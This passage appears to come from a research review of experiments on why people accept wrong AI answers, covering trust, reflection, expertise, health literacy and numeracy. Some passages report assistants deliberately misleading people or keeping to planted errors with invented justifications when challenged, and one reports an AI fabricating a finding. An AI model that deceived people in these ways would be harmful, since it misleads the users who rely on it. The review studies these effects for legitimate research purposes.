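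Second, the task was a reasoning test. If reflection scores mostly measure intelligence and numerical ability, people with high fluid intelligence would reject "10 cents" because they can solve the puzzle, but that ability wouldn't help them spot an invented birthday. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the puzzles capture only one form of thinking. They also didn't measure cognitive reflection as a separate trait, so their experiments can't show directly whether reflective people resist wrong answers to other kinds of question.

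The participants weren't typical of all users either. Everyone in the main Study 1 sample and 138 of the 485 people in Study 2 came from a university laboratory. They made up a little over a third of all participants, and the rest took part online.

### Haste, rewards and feedback

Studies 2 and 3 varied the conditions as well as looking at the person. In Study 2, about half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But among participants who opened the chat, those with the time limit followed wrong answers no more often than those without it (72.3% against 74.6%). The limit mainly made it harder to find the right answer after rejecting the assistant's. Trust was linked to following the assistant about equally strongly with and without the limit.

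How often people opened the chat made a much bigger difference. With no time limit, those who opened it at least twice solved 20.4% of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, while those who opened it once or never solved about half, roughly as many as people did without AI. Frequent users had an average trust score of 4.4, against 3.5 for the others, and a slightly lower need for cognition. Their fluid intelligence was the same. (The test behind this comparison has over 2,000 degrees of freedom for 485 people, so it must have counted each puzzle as a separate person. That exaggerates its certainty, although a difference of a whole point in trust is unlikely to be chance.)

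In Study 3, some participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Discernment therefore rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so rewards and feedback made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious in general.

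However, much of the improvement may have come from working harder on the puzzles, since the rewarded group also solved more without AI (64.2% against 42.4%). When the assistant was wrong, the rewarded group solved 45.5% and the control group 30.7%, which is 19 and 12 points below their own scores without AI. Each person attempted only one puzzle without AI, so the difference between these two drops is uncertain, but rewards and feedback didn't remove the harm from wrong answers.

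Shaw and Nave always combined rewards with feedback, so their experiment can't separate the two. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suggests that feedback matters. Participants discussed several questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong, and a final conversation measured how much they had come to rely on it. With feedback after every conversation, the assistant with a good record persuaded people 67% of the time and the one with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned whether to believe their assistant. Reliance also started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so most participants apparently trusted the assistant by default and needed outside information to stop.

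Some results suggest that reflecting during a task helps more reliably than having a reflective personality. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with ordinary access to ChatGPT accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations, while students whose task included a reflection step accepted 39.7%. Both groups still often followed its correct recommendations.

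Being asked to judge an answer may have a similar effect. Before their main experiment, Fabio and colleagues had 35 people judge whether answers to reflection puzzles were right, without telling them where the answers came from. These people rejected 62% to 65% of the tempting wrong answers, whereas the chat users in Shaw and Nave's first study rejected 20%. The two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, people who have to mark an answer right or wrong have more reason to check it than people who opened a chat to get one.

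### Headlines and trivia

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with factual statements that seems at first to contradict Shaw and Nave. The 1,192 American participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could change their answer. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also got an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3's explanation for one wrong verdict was that the Empire State Building has only 44 elevators, when it has more than 70.

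The table shows the average final ratings, worked out from the published regression coefficients.

| What the AI gave | False headlines | True headlines | False trivia | True trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Right verdict and explanation | 1.6 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Wrong verdict and explanation | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

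A wrong verdict was enough to make people believe false trivia statements more than true ones. For headlines, a wrong verdict led people to believe true and false ones almost equally, while a wrong explanation made them believe the false ones more. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less of a personal stake in trivia and so need less persuading.

At the end, participants solved three puzzles that test reflective thinking and rated the AI's trustworthiness. Scoring higher on the puzzles did not reliably protect people. A wrong verdict from the AI raised belief in a false headline by 0.71 points for someone with an average score and by about 0.61 points for someone one standard deviation higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the AI also explained its verdict, this small advantage disappeared.

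Reflective thinking may still protect people, even though these results aren't significant. For headlines without explanations, the data are compatible with a reflective person being about a third less affected. For trivia, reflective people were estimated to be slightly more affected, and the largest reduction compatible with the data is under a tenth.

Danry and colleagues' regression table shows that wrong AI verdicts misled people more when they trusted AI more. A wrong verdict raised belief in a false headline by about 0.5 points for people one standard deviation below average in trust and by about 1.2 points for people one standard deviation above. For false trivia, the figures were about 0.8 and 1.5. The additional effect of giving an explanation didn't depend on trust, which fits Danry and colleagues' statement that trust in AI does not necessarily protect people from deceptive explanations.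 The experiment therefore agrees with Shaw and Nave about trust, although here too participants rated their trust afterwards.

The studies still disagree about whether thinking ability protects people. If reflection scores mainly measure intelligence and numerical ability, as Otero and colleagues concluded, then Danry and colleagues tested something close to the fluid intelligence that protected people in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The most likely reason for the different results is the type of question. People can add up the prices to check that the ball doesn't cost 10 cents, but they can't use reasoning to work out how many elevators a building has.

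Another of Danry and colleagues' results fits this account. Some of the AI's explanations wouldn't have supported its verdict even if true. For example, the AI defended a headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza" by saying that the organisation was planning a bus tour. Wrong verdicts with illogical explanations raised belief in false headlines by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.9 for other wrong verdicts. People noticed some flaws that were visible in the text. The claim about 44 elevators has no such flaw, because it would prove the verdict right if it were true.

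The designs differed in other ways that could also explain the result. Everyone in Danry and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's verdict, so people who enjoy thinking couldn't protect themselves by not asking the AI, as they seem to have done in Study 1. The experiment also measured reflection with just three puzzles, a crude test that makes a real effect harder to detect. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), covers only the 589 people who rated headlines and describes the reflection analysis as exploratory. The trivia results, which are the most relevant to invented dates and names, appear only in the preprint.

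Other research on thinking styles is mixed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which people low in need for cognition were more likely to rely on AI when they shouldn't. But in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against their own views, were worse at judging whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors (odds ratio 0.72). Perhaps they also gave the AI's reasoning more benefit of the doubt.

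### People who prefer to let others decide

People may also rely on AI because they dislike making decisions. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, measured this tendency, called buckpassing, with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." They also measured vigilance, the habit of gathering and weighing information before deciding. Their 810 volunteers, aged 12 to 90, judged whether ten claims about food were facts or myths. For each claim, they could view ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong, and the instructions warned that the AI might make mistakes.

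People high in buckpassing looked at the verdict for 33% of the claims, compared with 25% for people low in it. This link fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers accounted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. People looked at the explanations for 14 seconds on average, but for about 1.2 seconds less with each standard deviation increase in buckpassing and about 1.2 seconds more with each standard deviation increase in vigilance. Of those high in buckpassing, 20% said they had relied on the AI all or most of the time, compared with 12% of those low in it.

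Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI. Their experiment didn't test this directly, because they didn't report how often people accepted the AI's wrong verdicts. Participants judged about 70% of the claims correctly, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between decision-making styles. The results suggest that buckpassers ask AI more questions and so see more wrong answers, but not that they accept a larger share of those answers.

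The same experiment has the rare advantage of having asked participants before the task how accurate they thought chatbots were. Those who thought chatbots were usually or always right had 1.3 times the odds of looking at a verdict and 1.4 times the odds of reporting more reliance. These effects are much smaller than those Shaw and Nave found for trust. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, which may have inflated their results. The smaller effects here are consistent with that but don't prove it, because the outcomes differ.

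A person's trust in AI may only weakly predict how much they rely on it, even when the link between the two is clear. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI's advice, equivalent to a correlation of about .24. More trusting dermatologists were better at taking correct advice but worse at sticking to their own correct judgement when the advice was wrong. A warning that only lowered their trust in the AI could therefore cause some wrong diagnoses as well as prevent others.

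## Does knowing the subject or using AI often protect people?

Knowing a subject protects people from a fabricated answer if they know the particular fact it gets wrong. General familiarity seems to help much less. There is little sign that frequent use teaches people where AI fails, probably because they never find out about most of its errors. Few experiments have compared experts with beginners, or heavy users with light ones, so there is less evidence on these questions than on trust in AI.

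### Wrong answers about Tolkien

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises an experiment, announced in November 2026, with people who had shown they knew *The Lord of the Rings* by passing a quiz. They then read chatbot answers that were either fluent or clumsy, and either correct or partly wrong. Most participants missed the errors, and they rated an eloquent chatbot with wrong answers as highly as a curt one with right answers.

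The equal ratings mean that the chatbot's good wording raised its ratings about as much as its errors lowered them. Both effects may have been small. If most people missed the errors, the errors can't have lowered the ratings much, so a modest advantage from fluent wording would have made up for them. Because everyone had passed the quiz, we can't tell from the experiment how much worse people who hadn't read the book would have done.

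Someone who knows a book well enough to pass a quiz on it may still not know the particular fact a chatbot gets wrong. For example, a fan may remember that Frodo leaves home in autumn, soon after his birthday, but not that the date is 23 September. If a chatbot says 25 September, the date will seem right to the fan because it fits what they remember.

Knowing the exact facts in question can protect people. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to summarise his own paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Memory wasn't part of the study, and the paper contained no such number. Illingworth says he caught the error only because he had written the paper. Someone who knew only the field might have found the claim surprising,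 but would have had to open the paper to reject it.

Small errors are also harder to notice than large ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people AI text that was genuine, slightly wrong or badly wrong. Participants found the genuine text most believable, the slightly wrong text less so, and the badly wrong text least believable.

Fluent wording makes matters worse by removing a fairly reliable sign of ignorance, since people who don't know a subject usually stumble over its terms. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem for those strategies. A conversational manner may have a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that it made people less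 wary of a chatbot even when its information was badly wrong.

### Detail, tone and certainty

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied two features of an answer's wording other than fluency, the amount of detail and the confidence of the tone. Their 304 American participants rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100%, before and after reading an AI's response to each. Detailed responses had at least two facts, two sources and two statistics, while brief ones had one fact and one source.

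The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("Undoubtedly"). The table combines both tasks, and its third column comes from the published counts.

| Tone of the response | Average move towards the AI's position, in points | Trials in which people moved away from it | Influence people felt, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 22.7% | 56.7 |
| Plain | 15.6 | 17.6% | 63.1 |
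| Emphatic | 13.2 | 17.5% | 61.9 |

A plain tone shifted people's views most. The odds that they reversed their view were also about 2.1 times as high with a plain tone as with a hedged one, while an emphatic tone did no better than a hedged one. The model wrote plainly by default, with no hedges until the researchers asked for some, so an assistant doesn't have to boast to be persuasive. Detail multiplied the odds of a reversal by about 2.4, and a specific figure such as Illingworth's 27% is the sort of detail that adds to the effect.

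In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, so the results show the effect of wording, not of errors. But participants didn't know this, and other research suggests that false arguments can be about as persuasive as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Neither side consistently shifted average belief more than the other, although arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes. People whose AI argued for the theory found the AI more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. However, the researchers had instructed those models to mislead, and a model with that instruction may argue harder than one that simply gets a date wrong.

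The clearest difference between users in Wu and colleagues' experiment was their initial certainty. Each standard deviation of extra certainty appears to have multiplied the odds of a reversal by about 0.4. If an average participant reversed half the time, one who was a standard deviation more certain would have reversed about 29% of the time. The wording had a much larger effect on people who started out unsure. They were also slightly more likely to misread which side the AI was on, which happened in about 10% of all trials.

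People can be certain and wrong, though. Participants judged 63% of the factual claims correctly on their own and 80% after reading the AI's response, so they still got one in five wrong just after seeing the correct answer. Those who were sure of a falsehood tended to keep believing it. Strong prior belief would protect people against a fabricated answer in the same way, but it wouldn't help them tell true answers from false ones.

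The experiment provides little evidence on whether experience with AI protects people. Nearly all the participants (97.5%) had at least basic experience with language models, and 85% had a degree. The researchers asked beforehand about familiarity with AI and trust in it, but did not include either in their statistical models.

### What frequent users learn

Daily users have more chances than occasional users to see an assistant fail, but they can learn only from the errors they discover. Suppose a woman asks 1,000 questions a year, the assistant gets 50 wrong, and she finds out about five. She would see an error rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%. Asking 10,000 questions would only make her surer of the wrong figure. She will also notice errors mostly in subjects she knows well, so the assistant will seem most reliable in the subjects where she is least able to judge it.

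Some experimental results fit this account. In the experiment with consistently right or consistently wrong assistants, people learned which kind they had only if they got feedback. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues got none, yet they moved about 3.5 points further towards the AI at the end of the session than at the beginning, compared with an average move of 13 points. This did no harm because the AI was right about the facts, but the participants couldn't have known that.

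Users' satisfaction with an AI tool is a poor guide to whether it helped them decide accurately. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people who use AI to get something done. In one, people choosing a car with an AI search tool enjoyed the experience more than people using ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate.

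Evidence on whether experience and AI literacy (an understanding of how AI works) protect people is mixed. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), cited by Blanchard and colleagues, found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI because they were more likely to see it as magical. This suggests that literacy protects people, but being willing to use AI isn't the same as believing its errors, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that nobody has yet studied the two together. *The Decision to Verify* found that people more familiar with chatbots did worse when the chatbot was wrong. A field experiment with management consultants also suggests that even experts struggle to recognise the tasks on which AI performs badly.

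These results can all be true, because using AI a lot, understanding how it works and knowing where it fails are different things. Knowing where it fails is probably the most useful. In another study in the review, describing the kinds of cases in which a particular AI tended to go wrong helped people detect its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three fields. By contrast, Spearing and colleagues (2025) gave people a general warning about AI as a source. The warning reduced their trust in AI but not the influence of the specific false claims they then read.

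The British housing question shows why specific knowledge might help more. A user who knows that chatbots sometimes apply English rules to Scotland can check whether an answer about notice periods uses the right country's rules. Having heard only that "AI makes mistakes" gives a user no reason to doubt one such answer more than another.

It also matters what people are confident about. In a 2025 survey led by H. P. Lee, knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. But the survey relied on self-reports, and people who feel able to do a task may not be able to do it. Those who overrate their ability may reject good advice along with bad.

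### Doubting and checking

People can know enough to suspect an error and still accept it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people, mostly students, who used an assistant with planted errors. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, and the assistant gave them a wrong ranking. They also summarised a 700-word science article, for which the assistant had 11 false details prepared, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which it had 20. When challenged, the assistant stuck to its answer and made up a justification.

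The researchers cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They kept the groups that predicted how many errors got through in data the software hadn't seen. The behaviour in these groups fell into five patterns.

| Behaviour | People who let more errors through | People who let fewer through |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Did so one to three times, sometimes editing the text |
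| Starting (article and trip) | No distinct pattern | Read the task closely before doing anything else |
| Consulting the AI (survival ranking) | Went back to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items on their own |
| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small corrections in particular places |
| Hesitating (survival ranking) | Paused, questioned the AI, then accepted its answer | No distinct pattern |

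The copying result partly reflects how the study measured errors. For the trip task, Liu and colleagues counted the errors left in the finished plan, so participants who pasted whole paragraphs would include more errors, whatever they believed. Participants were also told to use the assistant and had a 15-minute limit for each task, so copying was a sensible way to finish. Whether participants read the task first is more informative, because reading doesn't directly affect the error count. One participant who let few errors through asked the assistant about conditions on the moon and worked out the ranking from the answer, while others asked for the ranking itself.

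The hesitation pattern involved only nine people, but it is the most interesting of the five. One of the questions put to the assistant was "But there is no air on the moon?", which is a good objection to an answer that treats matches as vital there. Another participant explained his reasons for disagreeing to the assistant and reported that it had convinced him. These people had the relevant knowledge and used it to raise a doubt, but then took the doubt to the source of the error. (A real assistant might have corrected itself, whereas this one had orders not to.)

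Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Verification can also fail, as it did for the nine doubters. All 18 studies in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when somebody who knows a subject accepts an error, we can't tell from most of these studies whether they didn't suspect it or suspected it and didn't check.

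The gap in evidence is widest for the AI assistants that the review is mainly about, such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's help tool. People may well check these less because a familiar organisation provides them, but researchers have not yet produced evidence of this.

A simple model shows how the steps combine:

**errors caught = known + (1 − known) × suspected × exposed by checking**

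"Known" is the share of wrong answers that contradict something the user already knows and remembers at the time. "Suspected" is the share of the remaining wrong answers that the user doubts enough to check, and the last term is the share of those checks that reveal the error. An enthusiast who recognises 40% of errors, checks 10% of the rest, and finds the error in 80% of those checks would catch about 45% in total. A beginner who recognises only 5% but checks half of the rest, with the same 80% success rate, would catch 43%. If the beginner checks by asking the same chatbot again, and this exposes only 20% of the errors checked, the total would fall to about 15%.

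The beginner can match the enthusiast only by also checking about half of the right answers, which is a lot of work. Knowing the subject saves that work, but it may also make people feel they don't need to check.

Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents that cited cases an AI had invented. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the courts treated this as a failure of professional checking, not as an excusable fault in the tool. A public database of invented material in legal proceedings listed 1,434 cases by May 2026, but the rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. A lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists, so the lawyers who cited invented cases probably didn't check.

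## Are people with low health literacy or numeracy misled more often?

People with low health literacy or numeracy are probably misled more often, but only by some kinds of error. There is hardly any direct evidence. Numeracy should help people reject an answer that contradicts its own figures, and health literacy should help them catch an error that a medicine leaflet or a good website would correct. However, in the main experiment with wrong medical advice, participants only rated how well they understood health information, which is weak evidence of how well they actually do.

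### Tests and self-ratings

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information, and numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities and risks. The two overlap because much health information consists of doses, percentages and test results.

Researchers measure health literacy in two very different ways. One is to test people. In the Newest Vital Sign test, people read the nutrition label from a tub of ice cream and answer six questions about it, some requiring simple arithmetic. A score of 0 or 1 indicates limited health literacy, 2 or 3 probably limited, and 4 or more adequate, according to *Validation of the PAM-13 instrument in the Hungarian general population*. In other tests, people show that they know medical terms or fill in gaps in sentences.

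The other way is to ask people about themselves. On the eHealth Literacy Scale, people rate how far they agree with eight statements about their skill at finding, judging and using online health information. On a European questionnaire, they rate tasks from very easy to very difficult. *Psychometric Assessment of the European Health Literacy Survey Questionnaire (HLS-EU-Q16)* describes the short version, on which people who find at least 13 of the 16 tasks easy are classed as having sufficient health literacy, and those who find eight or fewer easy are classed as having inadequate health literacy.

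In *Effects of Objective and Subjective Health Literacy on Patients’ Accurate Judgment*, Schulz, Pessina and colleagues (2021) gave both the ice cream test and the eight statements to 362 adults in Italy. The correlation between the two scores was .06, so people's ratings of their own health literacy barely predicted how they did on the test.

The participants then judged two mock websites about treating depression. One recommended medication and psychotherapy, and the other repeated common myths and praised natural remedies. Participants also chose treatments for themselves, a relative and a friend. The first two rows of the table compare people with high and low scores on each measure.

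| | Higher tested literacy | Higher self-rated literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the good website (1 to 7) | 0.12 lower, not significant | 0.27 higher, borderline |
| Rating of the poor website (1 to 7) | 0.47 lower | 0.18 lower, not significant |
| Odds of choosing a sound treatment | 2.1 times as high | 0.7 times as high |

Schulz and colleagues conclude that only tested literacy can protect people from false health information, but the website ratings don't support this very well. Discernment depends on the difference between the two ratings, which was about 0.35 points larger among people with high test scores and about 0.45 points larger among people who rated themselves highly. People who rated themselves highly may therefore have been just as good at telling the sites apart. The treatment choices are better evidence, because people with high test scores made sounder choices, while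 people with high self-ratings made, if anything, worse ones.

Even for tested literacy, the effect on ratings of the poor website was only about 0.3 standard deviations. It fell just short of statistical significance once the analysis accounted for education and other differences, so some of the effect may have come from schooling in general.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may arise because people with low standards are satisfied both with their own abilities and with poor websites. Someone who knows how hard it is to judge a claim about a new drug may rate that task "difficult", while someone who believes the first page they find may rate it "easy". Among the 152 people with literacy results in *Characteristics of personal health information management groups*, the group that rated its own general literacy highest did worst on a health literacy test.

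The mismatch comes partly from people misjudging themselves, but *Health literacy, exercise self-efficacy, and physical activity in university students* points out that the measures also cover different skills. For example, a person could be good at reading food labels but bad at searching for information online.

### How many people have low skills

The best test-based figures on adult skills come from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, last run in 2022 and 2023. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* counts adults as low-skilled if they score at Level 1 or below in either literacy or numeracy. Such adults typically struggle to find one clearly stated fact in a short text, fill in a basic form, or do calculations with whole numbers and common measures.

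| Country | Adults with low literacy or numeracy |
|---|---|
| Japan | 13% |
| England | 24% |
| Germany | 26% |
| OECD average | 31% |
| United States | 37% |
| Chile | 61% |

On average, 26% of adults have low literacy and 25% have low numeracy, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. Since 31% are low in at least one, about 20% are low in both. Because of this overlap, an experiment would need many participants, or careful recruitment, to tell whether trouble with reading or trouble with numbers made people accept a wrong answer.

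Surveys of health literacy give much higher figures. *Health Literacy in Times of Societal Uncertainty* (Schaeffer, Griese and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55.7% of 2,648 people interviewed in Germany had low health literacy, more than twice the 26% of Germans with low tested skills. But this percentage depends on the cut-off. The survey used the long version of the European questionnaire, which has 47 tasks, and counted people as "low" if they called no more than about two-thirds of the tasks easy.

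Low health literacy was most common among Germans, at 72.6%, in tasks that involve judging health information, the skill people need most when an assistant gives a wrong answer. That figure doesn't measure how many would believe the answer, because people who say they find judging difficult may be more careful than those who say they find it easy. People with low health literacy may also see fewer wrong AI answers, since they tended to use most digital sources less than others did and only 17% of the population used AI for health information.

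### A positive test result

Suppose a condition affects 1 in 100 people. A test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. A woman with no symptoms takes the test, gets a positive result and asks an assistant what it means. The assistant tells her she has a 90% chance of being ill. The table shows what would happen if 1,000 people like her took the test.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
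|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

**chance of illness after a positive result = 9 ÷ 98 ≈ 9%**

The assistant has confused two percentages. The test is positive for 90% of people who are ill, but only 9% of people who test positive are ill. Healthy people are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces most of the positive results. The woman will probably be frightened for no good reason, and she may agree to a treatment she doesn't need if nobody repeats the test first.

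A numerate user who knows the three figures can find this error without any medical knowledge. But the calculation takes several steps, and the user has to think of counting the healthy people without being prompted. According to the OECD, adults at Level 1 in numeracy can manage one or two steps when the mathematics is explicit. Typically, only the 14% of adults at Level 4 or above can solve multi-step problems in which the relevant information may be implicit. So the wrong answer would probably mislead most people, not just the quarter with low numeracy.

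If 95% of people with low numeracy believed the assistant and 75% of everyone else did, those with low numeracy would make up 30% of the people misled, compared with 25% of all users. They would be at greater risk, but 70% of the people misled would not have low numeracy.

Numeracy also helps only if the figures are right. If the assistant had said that the condition affects 1 in 10 people, a user who calculated correctly would count 90 true positives and 81 false ones per 1,000 people and conclude that the chance of illness was 53%. To correct that error, the user would have to look up how common the condition is, which takes health literacy.

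If most wrong answers are of this second kind, numeracy won't make much difference overall. Suppose arithmetic could expose one error in ten, and numerate users caught half of those while other users caught a tenth. Numerate users would then catch 5% of all errors, and other users 1%. This fits the experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which high scores on reflection puzzles gave no reliable protection.

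### Wrong advice about five health problems

The experiment closest to this question is Denecke and Gabarron's *But it sounded confident* (2026). They recruited 115 adults through an online platform in August 2025, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. About 45% had already used a chatbot for medical advice.

Each participant read 15 short, AI-written exchanges with a medical chatbot, three about each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. The advice was accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five. The wording was confident in eight and tentative in seven, and seven included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the advice doesn't replace a medical opinion. For each exchange, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the advice was accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, and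 whether they would follow the advice or seek a second opinion.

Participants trusted the inaccurate advice about 2.0 points less than the accurate advice. The table shows how many of them agreed that each piece of wrong advice was accurate.

| Wrong advice about | Thought it accurate | Neutral | Thought it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
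| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |

On average, 23% of participants thought the wrong advice was accurate, and 75% thought the same of the accurate advice. Applying the formula for headlines to those shares gives a discernment of about 1.4, more than twice the figure for political headlines or for Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

This may overstate how well people would do with a real assistant, because the task asked them to judge accuracy and some of the errors were crude. Few people believed the wrong advice on heartburn, which was to ignore it because it is "never dangerous". Over a third of participants accepted the more plausible wrong advice about the headache, which was that it was probably eye strain or dehydration and that rest and water would help.

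Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's study were best at spotting the wrong advice about heartburn and among the worst at spotting the wrong advice about chest pain. This doesn't fit very well with the paper's suggestion that people spot false reassurance more easily when a problem is widely known to be serious, like chest pain, than when it is something like heartburn. A simpler explanation is that some errors sounded more plausible than others.

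Denecke and Gabarron decided themselves which advice was accurate, without asking a clinician to check. Participants also all saw the exchanges in the same order, so some may have become more suspicious as they went along.

### Tone and disclaimers

The next table gives average ratings from 1 to 7, worked out from the published results for each exchange.

| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
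|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice: chatbot sounded confident | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Accurate advice: would follow it | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Wrong advice: chatbot sounded confident | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Wrong advice: would follow it | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The wording had almost no effect on how confident the chatbot sounded. The accuracy of its advice changed confidence ratings by more than a point, perhaps because people who doubted the advice also thought it sounded less confident.

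Participants were more willing to follow wrong advice when the wording was tentative, but tone may not be the reason. Only two of the five wrong answers were tentative, and these two, about chest pain and the headache, were also the hardest for people to recognise as wrong. Wu and colleagues found the opposite, and their result is a better guide because they varied tone more systematically.

The effect of the disclaimers is just as hard to isolate. Between 50% and 89% of participants would seek a second opinion on advice with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% on advice without one. The highest figure with a disclaimer was for the wrong advice about heartburn, which most people had good reason to check with someone else whether or not they noticed the disclaimer. The disclaimers also differed in wording, so a clearer or more specific one might still work.

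### What a null result on a self-rated scale can show

Participants rated their confidence in understanding health information on a five-step scale. Each step up went with 0.11 points less trust in the chatbot, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .23). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.30 points less trust to 0.07 points more. Someone who was "extremely confident" might therefore trust the chatbot's advice up to 0.6 points less, or up to 0.14 points more, than someone two steps below who was "somewhat confident". This is some evidence against the idea that people who feel sure of their health literacy trust chatbots much more than others do.

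The study provides very little evidence on whether people with low health literacy are easier to mislead. Even on this scale, only six of the 115 participants rated themselves as not confident.

The analysis also combined trust in accurate and inaccurate advice, so opposite effects could cancel out, as they could for fluid intelligence in Shaw and Nave's Study 2. With ten accurate answers and five inaccurate ones, the effects would cancel out if each step up in health literacy raised trust in accurate advice by 0.2 points and lowered trust in inaccurate advice by 0.4 points. Detecting this would require testing whether literacy changed the effect of accuracy, and the published model doesn't include that test.

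Self-ratings would make a real effect hard to find even in a better analysis. Suppose that tested health literacy correlates at −.30 with accepting wrong advice, meaning that people with higher scores are misled less. If self-ratings correlate at only .06 with test scores, as in the Italian study, and are otherwise unrelated to acceptance, they would correlate with acceptance at −.30 × .06, or about −.02. A study would need roughly 24,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting that. Even if Denecke and Gabarron's question correlated at .30 with test scores, the study would still need nearly 1,000 participants. A null result with 115 participants is therefore to be expected whether or not health literacy protects people.

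### The shortage of tested skills

Few experiments, if any, seem to have given people wrong AI answers about health and also tested their health literacy or numeracy. Some recent experiments included related questions. *ReLay* (2026), which studied plain-language summaries written by AI, included a question that tested understanding of risk reduction, but every participant got it right, so it couldn't distinguish more numerate participants from less numerate ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which studied how to communicate the risks of using AI for health questions, asked participants factual questions about AI, but these tested their understanding of the tool rather than their health literacy.

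König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, did test knowledge of a health subject. Their 774 German participants answered questions about nutrition, then read one short ChatGPT text on diets, supplements or snacks. About half saw a note below the text saying that ChatGPT had written it. A nutrition scientist had checked all three texts and found them correct.

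The note made little or no difference. Participants rated their trust in the texts at 5.2 out of 7 on average with the note and 5.4 without it, a difference that could be chance. One reason is that many people didn't notice or remember the note. Only 41.5% of those shown it said afterwards that the text had named a source, and 35% correctly named ChatGPT or AI.

People who knew more about nutrition were more likely to name the source correctly, with an odds ratio of 1.15 for each extra question they answered correctly. The odds ratio for each extra year of education was 1.14. Three more years of education would raise a person's chance of naming the source from 35% to about 45%.

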